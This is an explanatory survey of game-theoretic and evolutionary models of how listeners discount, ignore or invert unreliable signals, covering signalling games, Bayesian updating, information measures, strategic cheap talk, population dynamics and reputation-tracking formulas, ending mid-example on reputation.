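# How Listeners Learn to Discount or Invert Unreliable Signals

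## What it means to discount, ignore or invert a signal

Many decisions rest on someone else's observation. A bird flees when it hears another bird's alarm call, a town prepares for a storm because of a forecast, and an AI agent acts on a report from another AI agent. In each case, a sender observes something and emits a signal about it, and a listener perceives the signal and chooses an action. How much the signal helps depends on its reliability, which is how well it predicts the state of the world that listeners take it to indicate.

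When a signal becomes less reliable, a listener can keep trusting it, or can discount, ignore or invert it. Discounting means giving the signal less weight. Ignoring is the extreme case of discounting, where the listener acts as if there were no signal. Inverting means treating the signal as evidence for the opposite of what it used to mean, as when a traveller turns right because a known liar recommended left. Philosophers, economists, biologists and computer scientists have studied these responses, and much of their work starts from the same small model.

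### The signalling game

The philosopher David Lewis introduced the model in 1969, and *Signals* (Skyrms, 2008) explains it clearly. The state of the world is random. The sender sees the state and sends a signal. The listener sees only the signal and chooses an act, and the payoffs depend on the state and the act together. Suppose food lies to the left or right of a rock. The sender can see it and makes one of two calls, A or B. The listener, behind the rock, goes left or right. If the listener finds the food, both eat.

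A sender strategy is a rule that assigns a call to each state, and a listener strategy is a rule that assigns an act to each call. If we leave out rules that give the same output every time, each side has two strategies. The sender can call A when the food is on the left and B when it is on the right, or the reverse. The listener can go left on A and right on B, or the reverse. In two of the four pairings, the listener finds the food every time, and Lewis named such a pairing a signalling system. The meaning of A lies in how the sender uses it and how the listener acts on it, not in its sound.

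The other two pairings fail every time, yet Skyrms points out that their signals carry just as much information as those in the successful pairings. If the sender calls A only when the food is on the right, A perfectly indicates food on the right, even if the listener always responds by running left. The problem is the listener's rule, and reversing that rule, which is inversion in its purest form, makes the pairing succeed every time.

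Ordinary words can also swap meanings. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) describes a job applicant who says "my ability is low" when it is high, and vice versa, and an employer who gives the demanding job to whoever claims low ability. This is an equilibrium, meaning that neither side gains by changing strategy alone, and everyone ends up in the right job. Once both sides have settled into the swapped usage, the employer has nothing to correct, so it makes sense to speak of inversion only relative to some earlier or standard usage.

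Skyrms and Barrett (2019), in *Propositional content in signals*, propose that a signal's literal content comes from the contexts in which sender and listener want the same thing. On their account, "wolf" still means wolf even if false cries come to outnumber true ones. But the information a cry carries depends on everything that goes along with it, including the shepherd boy's boredom, so a report can be literally false and still informative.

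Most of the signals at issue here are cheap talk, or non-binding messages that are free to send. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, defines a cheap-talk game as a signalling game in which the message itself has no effect on payoffs. The message can still have consequences, because people respond to it. Costly signals can be informative because some senders find them harder to produce. For example, if a qualification is much harder for weak candidates to obtain, an employer can learn something about a candidate from the fact that they have it. Every cheap-talk game has a babbling equilibrium, in which messages carry no information and listeners ignore them. Ignoring can sustain itself because a sender who is ignored has no reason to be informative, which in turn gives the listener no reason to pay attention. Farrell and Rabin think babbling is an absurd outcome for two people who share a language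 and an interest in being understood.

*Some dynamics of signaling games* (Huttegger, Skyrms and colleagues, 2014) distinguishes games in which the two parties' interests coincide, partly align or conflict totally. The distinction also applies to artificial agents. *Emergent Language* (Peters, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues, 2024) surveys research on agents that develop their own signals. It credits Lewis's game with shaping that field and treats the level of cooperation as a defining element of any setting in it.

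### How much an unreliable report is worth

Suppose now that the food is equally likely to be on either side, and that the sender's report is true with probability q, whichever side the food is on. The listener hears "left". Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the chance that the food really is on the left:

(q × ½) ÷ (q × ½ + (1 − q) × ½) = q

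With even starting odds, the listener's belief after the report simply equals the sender's reliability.

To say how much the listener has learned, one needs a measure of uncertainty. The usual one is entropy, from Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*. Its unit is the bit, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. For a question with two possible answers, one of them having probability q, the entropy is

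H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂ (1 − q)

The listener has one bit of uncertainty about where the food is before hearing the report, and H(q) bits afterwards. The difference, 1 − H(q), is the mutual information between the report and the food's location, which is the average amount by which hearing the report reduces the listener's uncertainty.

| Reliability q | Belief in "left" after the report "left" | Information (bits) | Better guess |
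|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.53 | left |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.03 | left |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | neither |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.28 | right |

Information falls off much faster than accuracy does. A source that is right 60% of the time carries about a twentieth of the information of one that is right 90% of the time. In the bottom row, the source is wrong 80% of the time, but it is exactly as informative as one that is right 80% of the time, because H(0.2) and H(0.8) are equal. A listener who knows this goes to the opposite side and finds the food 80% of the time, while one who trusts the report finds it only 20% of the time. The source in the third row is no better than a coin flip, so it helps neither listener.

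Shannon explains why counting correct digits is the wrong way to measure how much information a channel transmits. A channel that carries 1,000 binary digits a second and garbles one in a hundred transmits 919 bits a second, not 990, because the recipient does not know which digits are wrong. If noise makes half the digits wrong, the channel transmits nothing, even though 500 digits a second are still correct, because the recipient could get as many right by flipping a coin.

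When one outcome is much more likely from the start, a listener can take a report fully into account and still appear to ignore it. Suppose the food is on the left 90% of the time and a source that is correct 80% of the time reports "right". The chance that the food is on the right is now (0.1 × 0.8) ÷ (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2), or about 0.31. (A source that is wrong 80% of the time produces the same 0.31 by reporting "left".) The report has tripled the listener's belief in "right", but left is still the better bet, so the listener goes left whatever the source reports. Behaviour alone can therefore be a poor guide to whether a listener has stopped believing a signal.

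So far we have assumed that the listener knows q. More often, the listener has a claimed value and some doubt about it, and must estimate the true value from the sender's record. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (Noor and Yang, 2026) models this doubt formally. The listener applies Bayes' rule to a weighted mix of two sources. The source as described has weight τ, the degree of trust, and another source that the listener suspects may really be producing the signal has weight 1 − τ.

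Their formula fits the food example. Suppose the sender has a stated reliability of 0.9, and the listener suspects that the reports may be coin flips. With trust τ at one half, the effective reliability is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7, which is ordinary discounting. As trust falls to zero, the effective reliability falls to 0.5, so the listener ends up ignoring the report but never inverts it. If the listener instead suspects a habitual liar who is right only 10% of the time, the effective reliability is already 0.5 with τ at one half. With τ at one quarter it is 0.3, so the listener does better to invert the report. The listener's response depends as much on what it thinks the source might be, if not what it claims to be, as on how much it distrusts the source.

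In Noor and Yang's model, a fully trusting listener considers only how many times more likely the message is in one state than in another, while a partly trusting listener also considers how rare the message would be from an honest source. Their example is an email from a work acquaintance asking for money, a request so improbable that it suggests a scam.

Some models rule out inversion by definition. *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks* defines a less than fully reliable source as one that is more reliable than a randomizer but less reliable than a truth-teller. No source in that model can be worse than chance, so distrust can at most justify ignoring a source. This simplification is reasonable for many purposes, but it isn't an argument against inverting signals.

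### When to act on a doubtful signal

Whether a listener should respond to a signal depends on the possible losses as well as on what the listener believes. If responding means giving up C to prevent a loss L, it is worthwhile whenever the probability p of the event, given the signal, satisfies p × L > C, or equivalently p > C/L. When C is small compared with L, a small probability is enough to justify responding.

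Roulston and Smith (2004) apply the rule to Aesop's fable in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*. Responding to a cry costs six villagers an hour's work each at $10, or $60 in total. Losing three sheep at $200 each would cost them $600. The threshold is therefore 0.1, and the villagers should respond whenever the chance of a real wolf is more than 10%. Roulston and Smith put the false-alarm rate in the fable at around 67%. At that rate, the villagers were wrong to stay at home, because ignoring a cry had an expected cost of $200, compared with $60 for responding.

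The argument assumes that the boy was an honest forecaster whose cries reflected a real probability of wolves. If he cried out of boredom, the chance of a wolf after a cry could have been well below 10%, and the traditional moral still holds.

Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, uses the same inequality to explain why panic, pain and vomiting so often seem excessive. If fleeing uses 100 calories and a lion attack is equivalent to losing 10,000, fleeing is worthwhile whenever a noise carries more than a 1% chance of a lion. Nesse concludes that 99% of responses will be false alarms and still normal. Strictly, that figure holds for noises at the threshold, since louder and more lion-like noises more often come from a lion. The rule also helps explain Skyrms and Barrett's report that most alarm calls in some species are false, and it suggests that listeners may have good reason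 to keep heeding them.

People tolerate fewer false alarms than the rule implies they should, and a well-meaning sender may have to warn less often as a result. Roulston and Smith model a public that complies less as false alarms become more common. In their simplest version, the share of people who comply equals the probability threshold at which the forecaster issues warnings. When protection costs little compared with the loss, the best threshold is about 58%, far above C/L. The forecaster therefore withholds many justified warnings so that people will heed the rest.

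*Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems* (Ulvila and Gaffney, 2003) uses a day of simulated network traffic with 43 intrusions in 660,000 sessions. The detector catches 72% of intrusions and raises a false alarm in 15 of every 100,000 innocent sessions. Because innocent sessions are so common, only about 24% of the alarms are real. But missing an intrusion costs 500 times as much as responding to a false alarm in this example, so the administrator should still respond to every alarm.

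If intrusions were extremely rare (below about 7 in 100 million sessions), the best policy would be to dismiss every alarm. If they were common (above about 7 in 1,000), the best policy would be to treat every session as an intrusion, whether or not an alarm sounded. Ulvila and Gaffney observe that the best act can therefore be the opposite of the one the detector recommends. This differs from inversion, in which an alarm makes the listener think an intrusion is less likely. An administrator who dismisses an alarm still thinks an intrusion is somewhat more likely than before it sounded.

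### Why signals go wrong, and which failures a listener can invert

Error is the simplest cause of unreliability. The sender may misperceive something, or the message may be damaged on the way. Shannon distinguishes two kinds of damage. Distortion always changes a given signal in the same way, so the recipient can undo it as long as no two signals come out alike. If a crossed wire turns every 0 into a 1 and every 1 into a 0, for example, the recipient can swap the digits back once someone notices the fault. Noise changes a signal differently on different occasions, and in general the recipient cannot restore the original with certainty. A loose wire that flips half the digits at random destroys the message.

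Circumstances can also change while the sender stays the same. If intrusions became ten times rarer in the example above, the share of alarms that are true would fall from about 24% to about 3%, even with the same detector at the same settings. The listener would then have reason to believe each alarm less, but no reason to believe the opposite.

The remaining cause is opposed interests. Skyrms and Barrett mention a vendor in a bazaar who claims that all his handbags are genuine Louis Vuitton. Such a sender does not err at random, but a listener usually still cannot invert the signal. The vendor makes the same claim about every bag, real or fake, so the claim carries no information about the bag. A buyer who inferred from it that a bag must be fake would be relying on what they already knew about bazaars. For inversion to work, the sender must consistently say "left" more often when the food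 is on the right than when it is on the left.

Even a liar who always lies is much less useful when there are more than two possibilities. If there are two places to look and the liar says "left", the listener knows to look right. If there are ten equally likely places and the liar always names a wrong one at random, the listener can rule out only that place. This provides about 0.15 bits of information, compared with 3.3 bits from an honest report. The lie reveals the right place only if the liar follows a fixed system, such as always naming the next place along.

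An opposed sender can also adapt to the listener's response. Farrell and Rabin describe a job applicant who would like to seem slightly more capable than she is. If the employer discounts her claims, she can exaggerate them by the same amount. If only two messages are possible and the listener starts doing the opposite of what a liar recommends, the liar can mislead the listener again by telling the truth.

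## What models predict when sender and listener want different things

An applicant who exaggerates and an employer who discounts her claims could keep adjusting to each other indefinitely. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) identifies the equilibria, in which neither has a reason to adjust further. In its model, the sender observes a number, such as her own ability, and the listener chooses an action that matters to both of them. In every equilibrium, the sender divides the range of possible numbers into intervals and, in effect, reports only which interval contains the true number. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects mistakes in the proof that such equilibria exist, but the theorem still holds.

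### Mild conflict makes messages vaguer

Suppose an applicant's ability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The employer wants to assign a job whose level equals the applicant's ability, and the applicant wants a job higher by a fixed amount b. Each loses the square of the distance between the assigned level and their ideal one.

When b is 0.1, each applicant wants a job 0.1 above her ability. Exact claims about ability can't stay informative, because applicants would exaggerate more as the employer discounted more, but vague claims can. Suppose the applicant can say only "below 0.3" or "above 0.3", and the employer assigns the job in the middle of the stated range, which is 0.15 or 0.65. An applicant with ability 0.3 wants a job at 0.4, halfway between the two, so she doesn't care which she gets. Anyone weaker prefers the lower job and anyone stronger prefers the higher one,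 so nobody gains by lying. An applicant with ability 0.2 would like to exaggerate a little, but saying "above 0.3" would get her the job at 0.65, which is much further from the 0.3 she wants than the job at 0.15.

The sender's indifference at each boundary also makes each interval 4b longer than the one below it. N intervals therefore fit between 0 and 1 only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1. Four messages require b to be below 1/24, three below 1/12, and two below 1/4. Once b reaches 1/4, only the babbling equilibrium remains, even though interests are far from totally opposed. A stronger applicant still wants a higher job than a weaker one does, and the employer still wants to give the stronger applicant the higher job.

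The employer in this example never discounts or inverts a claim, because she reads each vague claim correctly. The conflict makes the claims less detailed. Crawford and Sobel also show, under some further assumptions, that both sides would choose the equilibrium with the most intervals if they had to choose before the sender learned the state.

A sender can also withhold detail when there are only a few states. *Content in Simple Signalling Systems* describes a game with three states, which we can assume are equally likely. In states 1 and 2, the listener's best act gives the listener a payoff of 10 and the sender 2, but this act is different in each state. A compromise act gives the listener 8 and the sender 10 in both states. In state 3, the same act is best for both, and each gets 10.

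The sender does best to use one message for states 1 and 2 and another for state 3. A listener who hears the first message could choose one of its two favourite acts, for an expected payoff of 5, but the compromise gives 8 for certain. Over the three states the listener averages 8.67, compared with 10 under full disclosure and at most 6.67 with no messages. The listener therefore has good reason to keep acting on the signals, even though the sender is deliberately hiding whether the state is 1 or 2. In *Deception as Cooperation*, Martínez criticises theories of deception that judge signals one at a time, because a signal that looks manipulative in isolation may belong to an arrangement that respects the interests of both sides.

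### Total conflict and the four-stage chase

Inversion becomes relevant when no compromise is available. In a variation on the earlier example, the food behind the rock is still equally likely to be on the left or the right, but the sender is a rival. The listener eats if it goes to the correct side, and otherwise the sender eats.

Suppose the sender starts out honest and the listener follows the reports. The listener wins every time, so the sender has reason to swap its messages. A listener who still follows them now loses every time and has reason to invert them. Once the listener inverts them, the sender's best reply is to tell the truth again, because the listener will misread it. The listener's best reply is then to follow the reports again, which restarts the cycle.

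| Sender | Listener | Who eats | Who gains by changing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Follows | Listener | Sender |
| Flipped | Follows | Sender | Listener |
| Flipped | Inverts | Listener | Sender |
| Honest | Inverts | Sender | Listener |

At every stage, the message identifies the state perfectly and the listener's act depends perfectly on the message. With two equally likely states, the message carries one bit of information, as much as a sender and listener with identical interests could exchange. The sender and listener alternate in profiting from it. Martínez and Godfrey-Smith (2015), in *Common Interest and Signaling Games*, describe this pattern as sequential exploitation.

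The chase can mislead a listener who relies on a long record. If each stage lasts equally long, the sender is honest in half the rounds of a full cycle, an average reliability of 0.5. A listener who pooled all the rounds would conclude that the messages were worthless, although they were perfectly informative in every round. To use them, the listener must work out which stage it is in before the sender moves on.

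With two strategies on each side, this is the game of matching pennies, in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. To find its equilibrium, let h be the probability that the sender is honest and f the probability that the listener follows. The listener eats with probability

hf + (1 − h)(1 − f)

If the probability that the sender is honest, h, is above ½, the listener should always follow the message, and the sender should then stop being honest. If h is below ½, the listener should always invert the message, and the sender should then become honest. The listener is indifferent between following and inverting only at h = ½. By the same argument, the sender is indifferent only when the probability that the listener follows, f, is also ½. Messages are then true half the time, so they carry no information.

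The sender's messages still carry no information at equilibrium when the players can also use strategies that ignore the state or the message. The listener can always secure a 50% chance of eating by picking a side at random, and the sender can keep that chance from exceeding 50% by sending messages at random. If the messages carried any information, a listener who knew the sender's strategy could do better than 50%, so the sender would have reason to change strategy.

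### What happens in populations that adapt

The equilibrium is where the chase could stop, but nothing so far shows that it would. To find out, researchers need a rule for how strategies change. The most common one is the replicator dynamics, which describes a large population in which successful strategies spread. If a share xᵢ of senders uses strategy i, that share changes at the rate

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(πᵢ − π̄)

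where πᵢ is the strategy's average payoff and π̄ is the average payoff of all senders. Listeners form a second population that follows the same rule. The growth can stand for biological reproduction or for people copying those who do well. The basic version leaves out mutation, so a strategy that nobody uses never appears.

Vieira and Fontanari (2025), in *When Less is More*, apply the rule to senders who report a coin toss and want listeners to get it wrong. Let x be the share of senders who lie and y the share of listeners who believe them. Disbelieving a report about a coin means inferring the opposite, so it amounts to inversion. If a win pays 1 and a loss pays 0, the replicator equations become

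dx/dt = x(1 − x)(2y − 1)

dy/dt = −y(1 − y)(2x − 1)

Liars therefore spread as long as more than half of the listeners are believers, and believers decline as long as more than half of the senders are liars. The two populations cycle smoothly through the four stages of the chase, around the point where both are evenly split, but never reach it. A message carries about half a bit of information when 90% of senders are liars, and none when senders are evenly split.

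Vieira and Fontanari also simulated finite populations, where chance matters as it does in real ones. Individuals occasionally compare themselves with someone in the same role and copy that person's strategy if it did better. The groups follow the predicted orbit for a while, then drift off it until all senders use one strategy and all listeners use one. With equal stakes and an even start, a quarter of the runs end in each of the four possible pairings. One of these pairs lying senders with listeners who invert, so permanent inversion is as likely as permanent trust.

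When the stakes are unequal, the side with less to gain or lose usually wins. Members of the side with more at stake copy their successful peers faster, so that side tends to settle on a single strategy first. The other side still has both of its strategies and can adopt the one that exploits its opponents. Listeners who adapt fast can therefore become frozen, meaning that their policy stays fixed while the sender's can still change.

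The listeners stay trapped on the losing side only if none of them ever retries the abandoned response. A single listener who did would start winning, and others would copy it. I therefore think the result shows the danger of a population losing its variety more than a general advantage of being slow.

### Between agreement and conflict

Most senders and listeners have interests that partly overlap. Martínez and Godfrey-Smith measured how communication varies with the degree of overlap, in games with three equally likely states, three messages and three acts. Their measure of common interest, C, compares how the sender and the listener rank the acts in each state.

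Calculating C involves checking, for each state and each pair of acts, whether the sender and listener prefer the same act. When the states are equally likely, C is the share of these comparisons on which they agree. In one of the paper's examples, three states with three pairs of acts each give nine comparisons. The parties disagree about two pairs in the first state, none in the second and two in the third, so they agree on five of the nine comparisons and C is about 0.56. C is 1 when their rankings are identical in every state and 0 when they are reversed in every state.

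For each of the ten possible values of C, Martínez and Godfrey-Smith generated 1,500 games with random payoffs between 0 and 99. They ran each game from 1,000 random starting points under the replicator dynamics, for a total of 15 million runs. Each population began as a mixture of all 27 possible strategies. At time 1,000, they measured the mutual information between the state and the listener's act and counted a run as communication if this information exceeded a thousandth of a bit.

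The share of runs with communication rose smoothly with C, from almost none at C = 0 to a large majority at C = 1. Even with perfect agreement (C = 1), communication never evolved in 165 of the 1,500 games, because the same act was best in every state and the listener had nothing to learn. Because the threshold for communication was low, the curve shows how often some information got through, not how much.

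An earlier study by the same two philosophers, *Communication and Common Interest* (Godfrey-Smith and Martínez 2013), looked only for equilibria. It found nearly the same relationship between C and the share of games with an informative equilibrium. It also found a few informative equilibria at C = 0, although the food example seems to rule them out.

Information can get through even when sender and listener rank the acts in opposite orders, because they may still have room to compromise. In one game, the listener's favourite act in state 1 pays the listener 6 and the sender 0, while a second-best act pays each of them 5. In state 2, the first act pays the listener nothing and the compromise pays it 4. The sender uses the same message always in state 1 and half the time in state 2. On hearing it, the listener expects 4 from the first act and about 4.7 from the compromise, so it chooses the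 compromise. The ambiguity protects the sender from getting 0 in state 1, and the messages still carry 0.67 bits of information out of a possible 1.58.

Requiring C = 0 is thus weaker than requiring a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is always the other's loss. Godfrey-Smith and Martínez do not claim that informative equilibria exist in zero-sum games.

### Information that survives through exploitation

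In the 2015 simulations, no run at C = 0 moved towards an informative equilibrium, yet about ten thousand were still transmitting information at time 1,000. That is 2% of the runs at C = 0 if there were half a million, as Martínez and Godfrey-Smith state, but 0.7% if there were 1.5 million, as their design implies. Most of the ten thousand had entered persistent cycles. One cycle arose in the following game, where each cell gives the sender's payoff and then the listener's.

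| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act 1 | 31, 7 | 0, 95 | 57, 26 |
| Act 2 | 5, 71 | 99, 1 | 15, 62 |
| Act 3 | 17, 66 | 62, 23 | 28, 48 |

Almost all senders use message 2 in state 1 and message 1 in state 3. In state 2, some send message 1 and others send message 2. Listeners always answer messages 2 and 3 with act 3, but some answer message 1 with act 1 and others with act 2.

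When few senders use message 1 in state 2, the message nearly always means state 3, where act 2 gives the listener a payoff of 62 and the sender only 15. More listeners therefore choose act 2. But act 2 gives the sender 99 in state 2, so more senders start using message 1 there too.

Once more than about 28% of the uses of message 1 come from state 2, listeners do better with act 1, which gives them a payoff of 95 in that state instead of 1. As listeners switch to act 1, senders who use message 1 in state 2 get nothing, while message 2 would get them 62, so they go back to message 2. Message 1 is then again sent mainly in state 3, and the cycle repeats. The listeners' changes trail the senders' by about three units of time.

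Throughout the cycle, the information transmitted stays between 0.67 and 0.69 bits. Some of it always stays reliable because senders never use message 1 in state 1, so a listener who hears that message can rule out state 1. The listener changes its response to only one message, whereas in the food game it inverts its responses completely.

Other runs at C = 0 looked chaotic. In one of them, the sender was perfectly informative about half the time, and the listener made full use of the information, up to at least time 60,000. This result depended on strategies falling to minute shares of the population and then recovering to dominate it. No real population is large enough for a share below one in ten billion to mean much, and when Martínez and Godfrey-Smith treated such shares as extinct, the perfectly informative episodes disappeared.

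The philosopher Elliott Wagner had already found chaos in 2012 in a stricter setting, a zero-sum signalling game with no informative equilibrium. Huttegger and colleagues report that the replicator dynamics keeps the populations in this game away from equilibrium, and that their signals still carry information, in varying amounts.

### How much depends on mutation and population size

These results call for caution mainly because a little mutation removes them. Martínez and Godfrey-Smith repeated their simulations with a 0.5% chance that an individual would switch at random to another strategy. Communication still rose smoothly with C, but at C = 0 no run ended with communication.

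In the coin-toss game, for example, random switching always pushes the population towards an even split. When most senders lie, it turns more liars into truth-tellers than the reverse, and when most are honest, it does the opposite. Each orbit is therefore slightly smaller than the last, and the populations spiral into the half-and-half point, where messages carry no information.

Most real learners experiment or make mistakes, so a large population with opposed interests seems more likely to end in babbling than in endless exploitation. This result doesn't carry over directly to two individuals who each switch to the best reply to the other's last move. They have no population average that could settle down, and they can keep changing their behavior for as long as both respond this way. Martínez and Godfrey-Smith also leave open whether communication could survive at C = 0 if some mutations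 were more likely than others.

Small populations can communicate more than equilibrium analysis predicts. Huttegger and colleagues discuss a game in which the sender always wants the listener to choose the act "high", while the listener wants to choose it only when the state is high. The game's only equilibria are uninformative, but in simulations of a small population with rare mutations, individuals signalled perfectly 57% of the time and were at an equilibrium only 19% of the time.

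The population moves into honest signalling more easily than it moves out because the payoff gains are larger on the way in. Moving from silence to honest signalling raises the sender's expected payoff from 0.48 to 0.88 and the listener's from 0.6 to 1. A sender who then exploits the listener's trust gains only a further 0.12. The effect shrinks as the population grows.

### When several listeners hear the same signal

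All the models described so far have one kind of listener. *Why Animals Lie* (Rowell, Ellner and Reeve, 2006) models a signal that reaches several kinds of listener with different stakes, such as potential mates and competitors. Senders and listeners both adjust their behaviour to current payoffs. In this model, senders can lie fairly often without listeners losing all belief in the signal.

In male green frogs, for example, a deep croak indicates a large male, but some small males lower their voices. A rival who hears a deep croak can retreat or attack, and attacking a male who really is large is dangerous. Rowell told The New York Times (2006) that challengers are unwilling to take that risk. If losing a fight does four times as much harm as winning the territory does good, rivals do better to retreat as long as fewer than four in five deep croaks come from small males.

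Listeners can also do less about lies when a signal reaches more than one group. Male frogs sometimes attack those who approach in response to their mating calls. This deception helps them against rivals who wait nearby to intercept females, but it occasionally harms the females too. The calls mislead females rarely enough that they still do better by trusting them than by ignoring them.

Modellers disagree about how readily mixtures of honest and dishonest signalling arise. In *When honesty and cheating pay off*, Számadó (2017) notes that some simulations of aggressive bluffing had produced a wide variety of honest and dishonest strategies while others had produced none, and he tried to identify which assumptions caused the difference. *Social structure, opportunistic punishment and the evolution of honest signaling* describes a mixture of honesty and occasional deception that depends on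 how heavily the group punishes liars.

In other models, lying eventually loses its advantage. *The evolution of signaling and monitoring in plant–fungal networks* considers plants that can warn their neighbours of an attack through shared fungi. Selection can favour false alarms because they make competing neighbours waste resources on defence. Selection then favours neighbours that ignore alarms, so false alarms no longer benefit the sender. The plants can only vary how strongly they respond to an alarm, so ignoring it is the most distrustful response available to them.

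Whether a model produces inversion thus depends partly on whether its designers allow it. *Exploration enhances cooperation in the multi-agent communication system* (2026) allows it. Players may signal cooperation, at no loss of payoff, before deciding whether to help each other, and under some strategies they cooperate after silence but defect after the signal. *Network Topology Shapes AI Intervention Effectiveness on Deception* (2026) instead pits deceivers against truth-tellers and investigators. Investigators lose some payoff when they challenge deception, but they can expose the deceiver to a penalty. An investigator can therefore check a doubtful message instead of guessing whether to follow it or do the opposite.

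## Models of a listener judging individual senders

A listener who can tell senders apart can keep a record of each one and trust some more than others, rather than treating each as the average sender in the population. Estimating a sender's reliability from its record is a statistical problem with a standard solution, but that solution works less well when the sender knows the listener is keeping a record.

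### Counting true and false reports

Suppose the listener eventually finds out whether each report was true. Before the first report, it considers every reliability between 0 and 1 equally likely. Bayes' rule turns this uniform starting point into a beta distribution, a curve over the possible reliabilities x whose height is proportional to

x^(α − 1) × (1 − x)^(β − 1)

Here α is one more than the number of true reports and β is one more than the number of false ones. The mean of the curve is α/(α + β), which is also the probability that the next report will be true. After t true and f false reports, the estimate is therefore

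(t + 1) ÷ (t + f + 2)

*The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) bases a reputation score for online traders on this formula. A trader with seven good outcomes and one bad one gets an estimate of 0.8.

A sender with 40 true reports and no false ones has an estimated reliability of 41/42, or 0.98. If it then starts lying every time, the estimate after f lies is 41/(42 + f), which reaches one half at the 40th lie and drops below it at the 41st. A sender that had told the truth 400 times would have to lie 401 times before its estimate dropped below one half. The estimate falls this slowly because the formula assumes that each sender has one fixed reliability, in which case the order of the reports doesn't matter.

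Jøsang and Ismail's remedy is a forgetting factor. Before adding each new report, the listener multiplies its counts of true and false reports by a number below 1, such as 0.9. The newest report then has a weight of 1, the one before it 0.9, and the one before that 0.81. Forty true reports add up to 9.85 instead of 40, and seven lies are enough to bring the estimate below one half.

| Lies after 40 true reports | Estimate, full memory | Estimate, forgetting factor 0.9 |
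|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| 7 | 0.84 | 0.48 |
| 20 | 0.66 | 0.18 |
| 41 | 0.49 | 0.09 |

Seven lies would also be enough after 400 true reports, because the early ones have faded to almost nothing.

### The price of a short memory

A listener who steadily forgets old reports can never become very sure of any sender. ElSalamouny, Krukow and Sassone (2009), in *An analysis of the exponential decay principle in probabilistic trust models*, prove that this forgetting limits the total weight of a sender's record. If each report's weight is multiplied by 0.9 whenever a new one arrives, even an endless record counts for no more than ten fresh reports. With a factor of 0.5, the limit is two, and a single failure after five successes lowers the estimate of the sender's reliability to just under one half.

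Forgetting older reports can make a listener misjudge honest senders who sometimes make mistakes. Suppose a sender is right 70% of the time and never lies. With full memory and a few hundred reports, the estimate settles close to 0.7 and has almost no chance of dropping below one half. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, four mistakes in a row can pull the estimate from its usual level to below one half. Across all possible bad runs, the listener wrongly rates this sender as worse than a coin flip about one time in thirty.

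The right factor depends on how often senders change, and ElSalamouny and colleagues found no established method for choosing it. They prefer to model the changes directly with a hidden Markov model. In this model, the sender switches at random between modes hidden from the listener, who infers the current mode from the reports.

Suppose a sender tells the truth 95% of the time in one mode and 5% in the other, and has a 1% chance of switching before each report. After a long run of true reports, one lie raises the probability of the lying mode to only about 17%, since honest senders also make mistakes. A second lie in a row raises it to 80%, and the listener should start inverting the reports. This takes two lies rather than seven, and an honest sender would rarely trigger it by accident. But the listener has to know in advance that the lying mode exists and roughly what it looks like.

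### Lies that never enter the record

All these estimates assume that the listener finds out which reports were false. Arcaklioglu and Eksin (2026), in *Dynamic Persuasion*, study what happens when the listener finds out about only some of them. A seller of used phones knows which phones are bad and can either admit it or call them excellent. The seller's public score goes up after an honest admission and down after a detected lie. It doesn't change after an undetected lie or the sale of a good phone.

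If the seller lies about a share u of the bad phones and buyers detect a share γ of the lies, the score settles around

(1 − u) ÷ (1 − u + γu)

A seller who lies about half the bad phones and gets caught 30% of the time ends up scoring 0.77, although their true honesty is 0.5. More forgetting doesn't help, because the undetected lies were never recorded.

A buyer who knows γ can undo the distortion by calculating the lying rate from the score r as (1 − r)/(1 − (1 − γ)r), which gives one half for a score of 0.77. In Arcaklioglu and Eksin's main example, 30% of the phones are good, and buyers on average lose as much from a bad phone as they gain from a good one. If buyers take the score at face value, the seller does best by calling half the bad phones good, and makes a sale in 42% of periods. It can sell in at most 30% of periods when buyers correct the score. These figures hold in the limit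 where the score adjusts slowly.

In that limit, the seller also gains nothing by building up its score and then running it down. Over a full cycle, it must rebuild whatever credibility it uses up, so it does just as well by holding the score at the best level. This result assumes that every sale is worth the same to the seller. In Arcaklioglu and Eksin's simulations with seasonal demand, the seller does gain from such cycles.

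### A good record when the stakes change

Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, examined when an agent should exploit its reputation. The listener doesn't know the sender's motives and can learn about them only from the sender's conduct. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, describes the central case, in which the sender is either a friend who always tells the truth or an enemy whose interests oppose the listener's. The enemy sometimes tells the truth to build its reputation and sometimes lies to exploit it.

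Whether an enemy sender should lie now or wait depends on the stakes. Suppose the sender and listener play the food game from earlier ten times, with the first nine rounds worth 1 each and the last worth 20. The listener follows a sender that has never lied, but after one lie it knows the sender is an enemy and picks a side at random from then on.

An enemy that lies in the first round wins 1. It then wins half the remaining rounds on average, for an expected total of 1 + 4 + 10 = 15. An enemy that tells the truth nine times and lies in the last round wins 20. Waiting is better whenever the last round is worth more than 10. If all ten rounds were worth 1, lying at once would win 5.5 on average, and waiting would win 1.

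The beta formula would give this enemy an estimated reliability of 10/11 just before its lie, because it wrongly treats nine low-stakes reports as a sample of how the sender behaves at high stakes. How much a record reveals about motives depends on how much more likely a friend is than an enemy to produce it. Nine true reports multiply the odds of a friend by 512 if an enemy would tell the truth half the time in small rounds, but leave the odds unchanged if an enemy would always tell the truth in them.

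Salonen and Wiberg (1987), in *Reputation Pays*, describe a case in which a good record is nearly worthless for most of the game. A board fills a post for each of five periods. It can choose a safe candidate, worth 0.5 to the board, or a gifted one, worth 1 if he follows the board's preferred policy and 0 if he doesn't. The board thinks the gifted candidate has a one-in-three chance of sharing its preferences. If he doesn't share them, he still follows the board's policy for the first three periods, because holding the post later is worth more to him than getting his way now.

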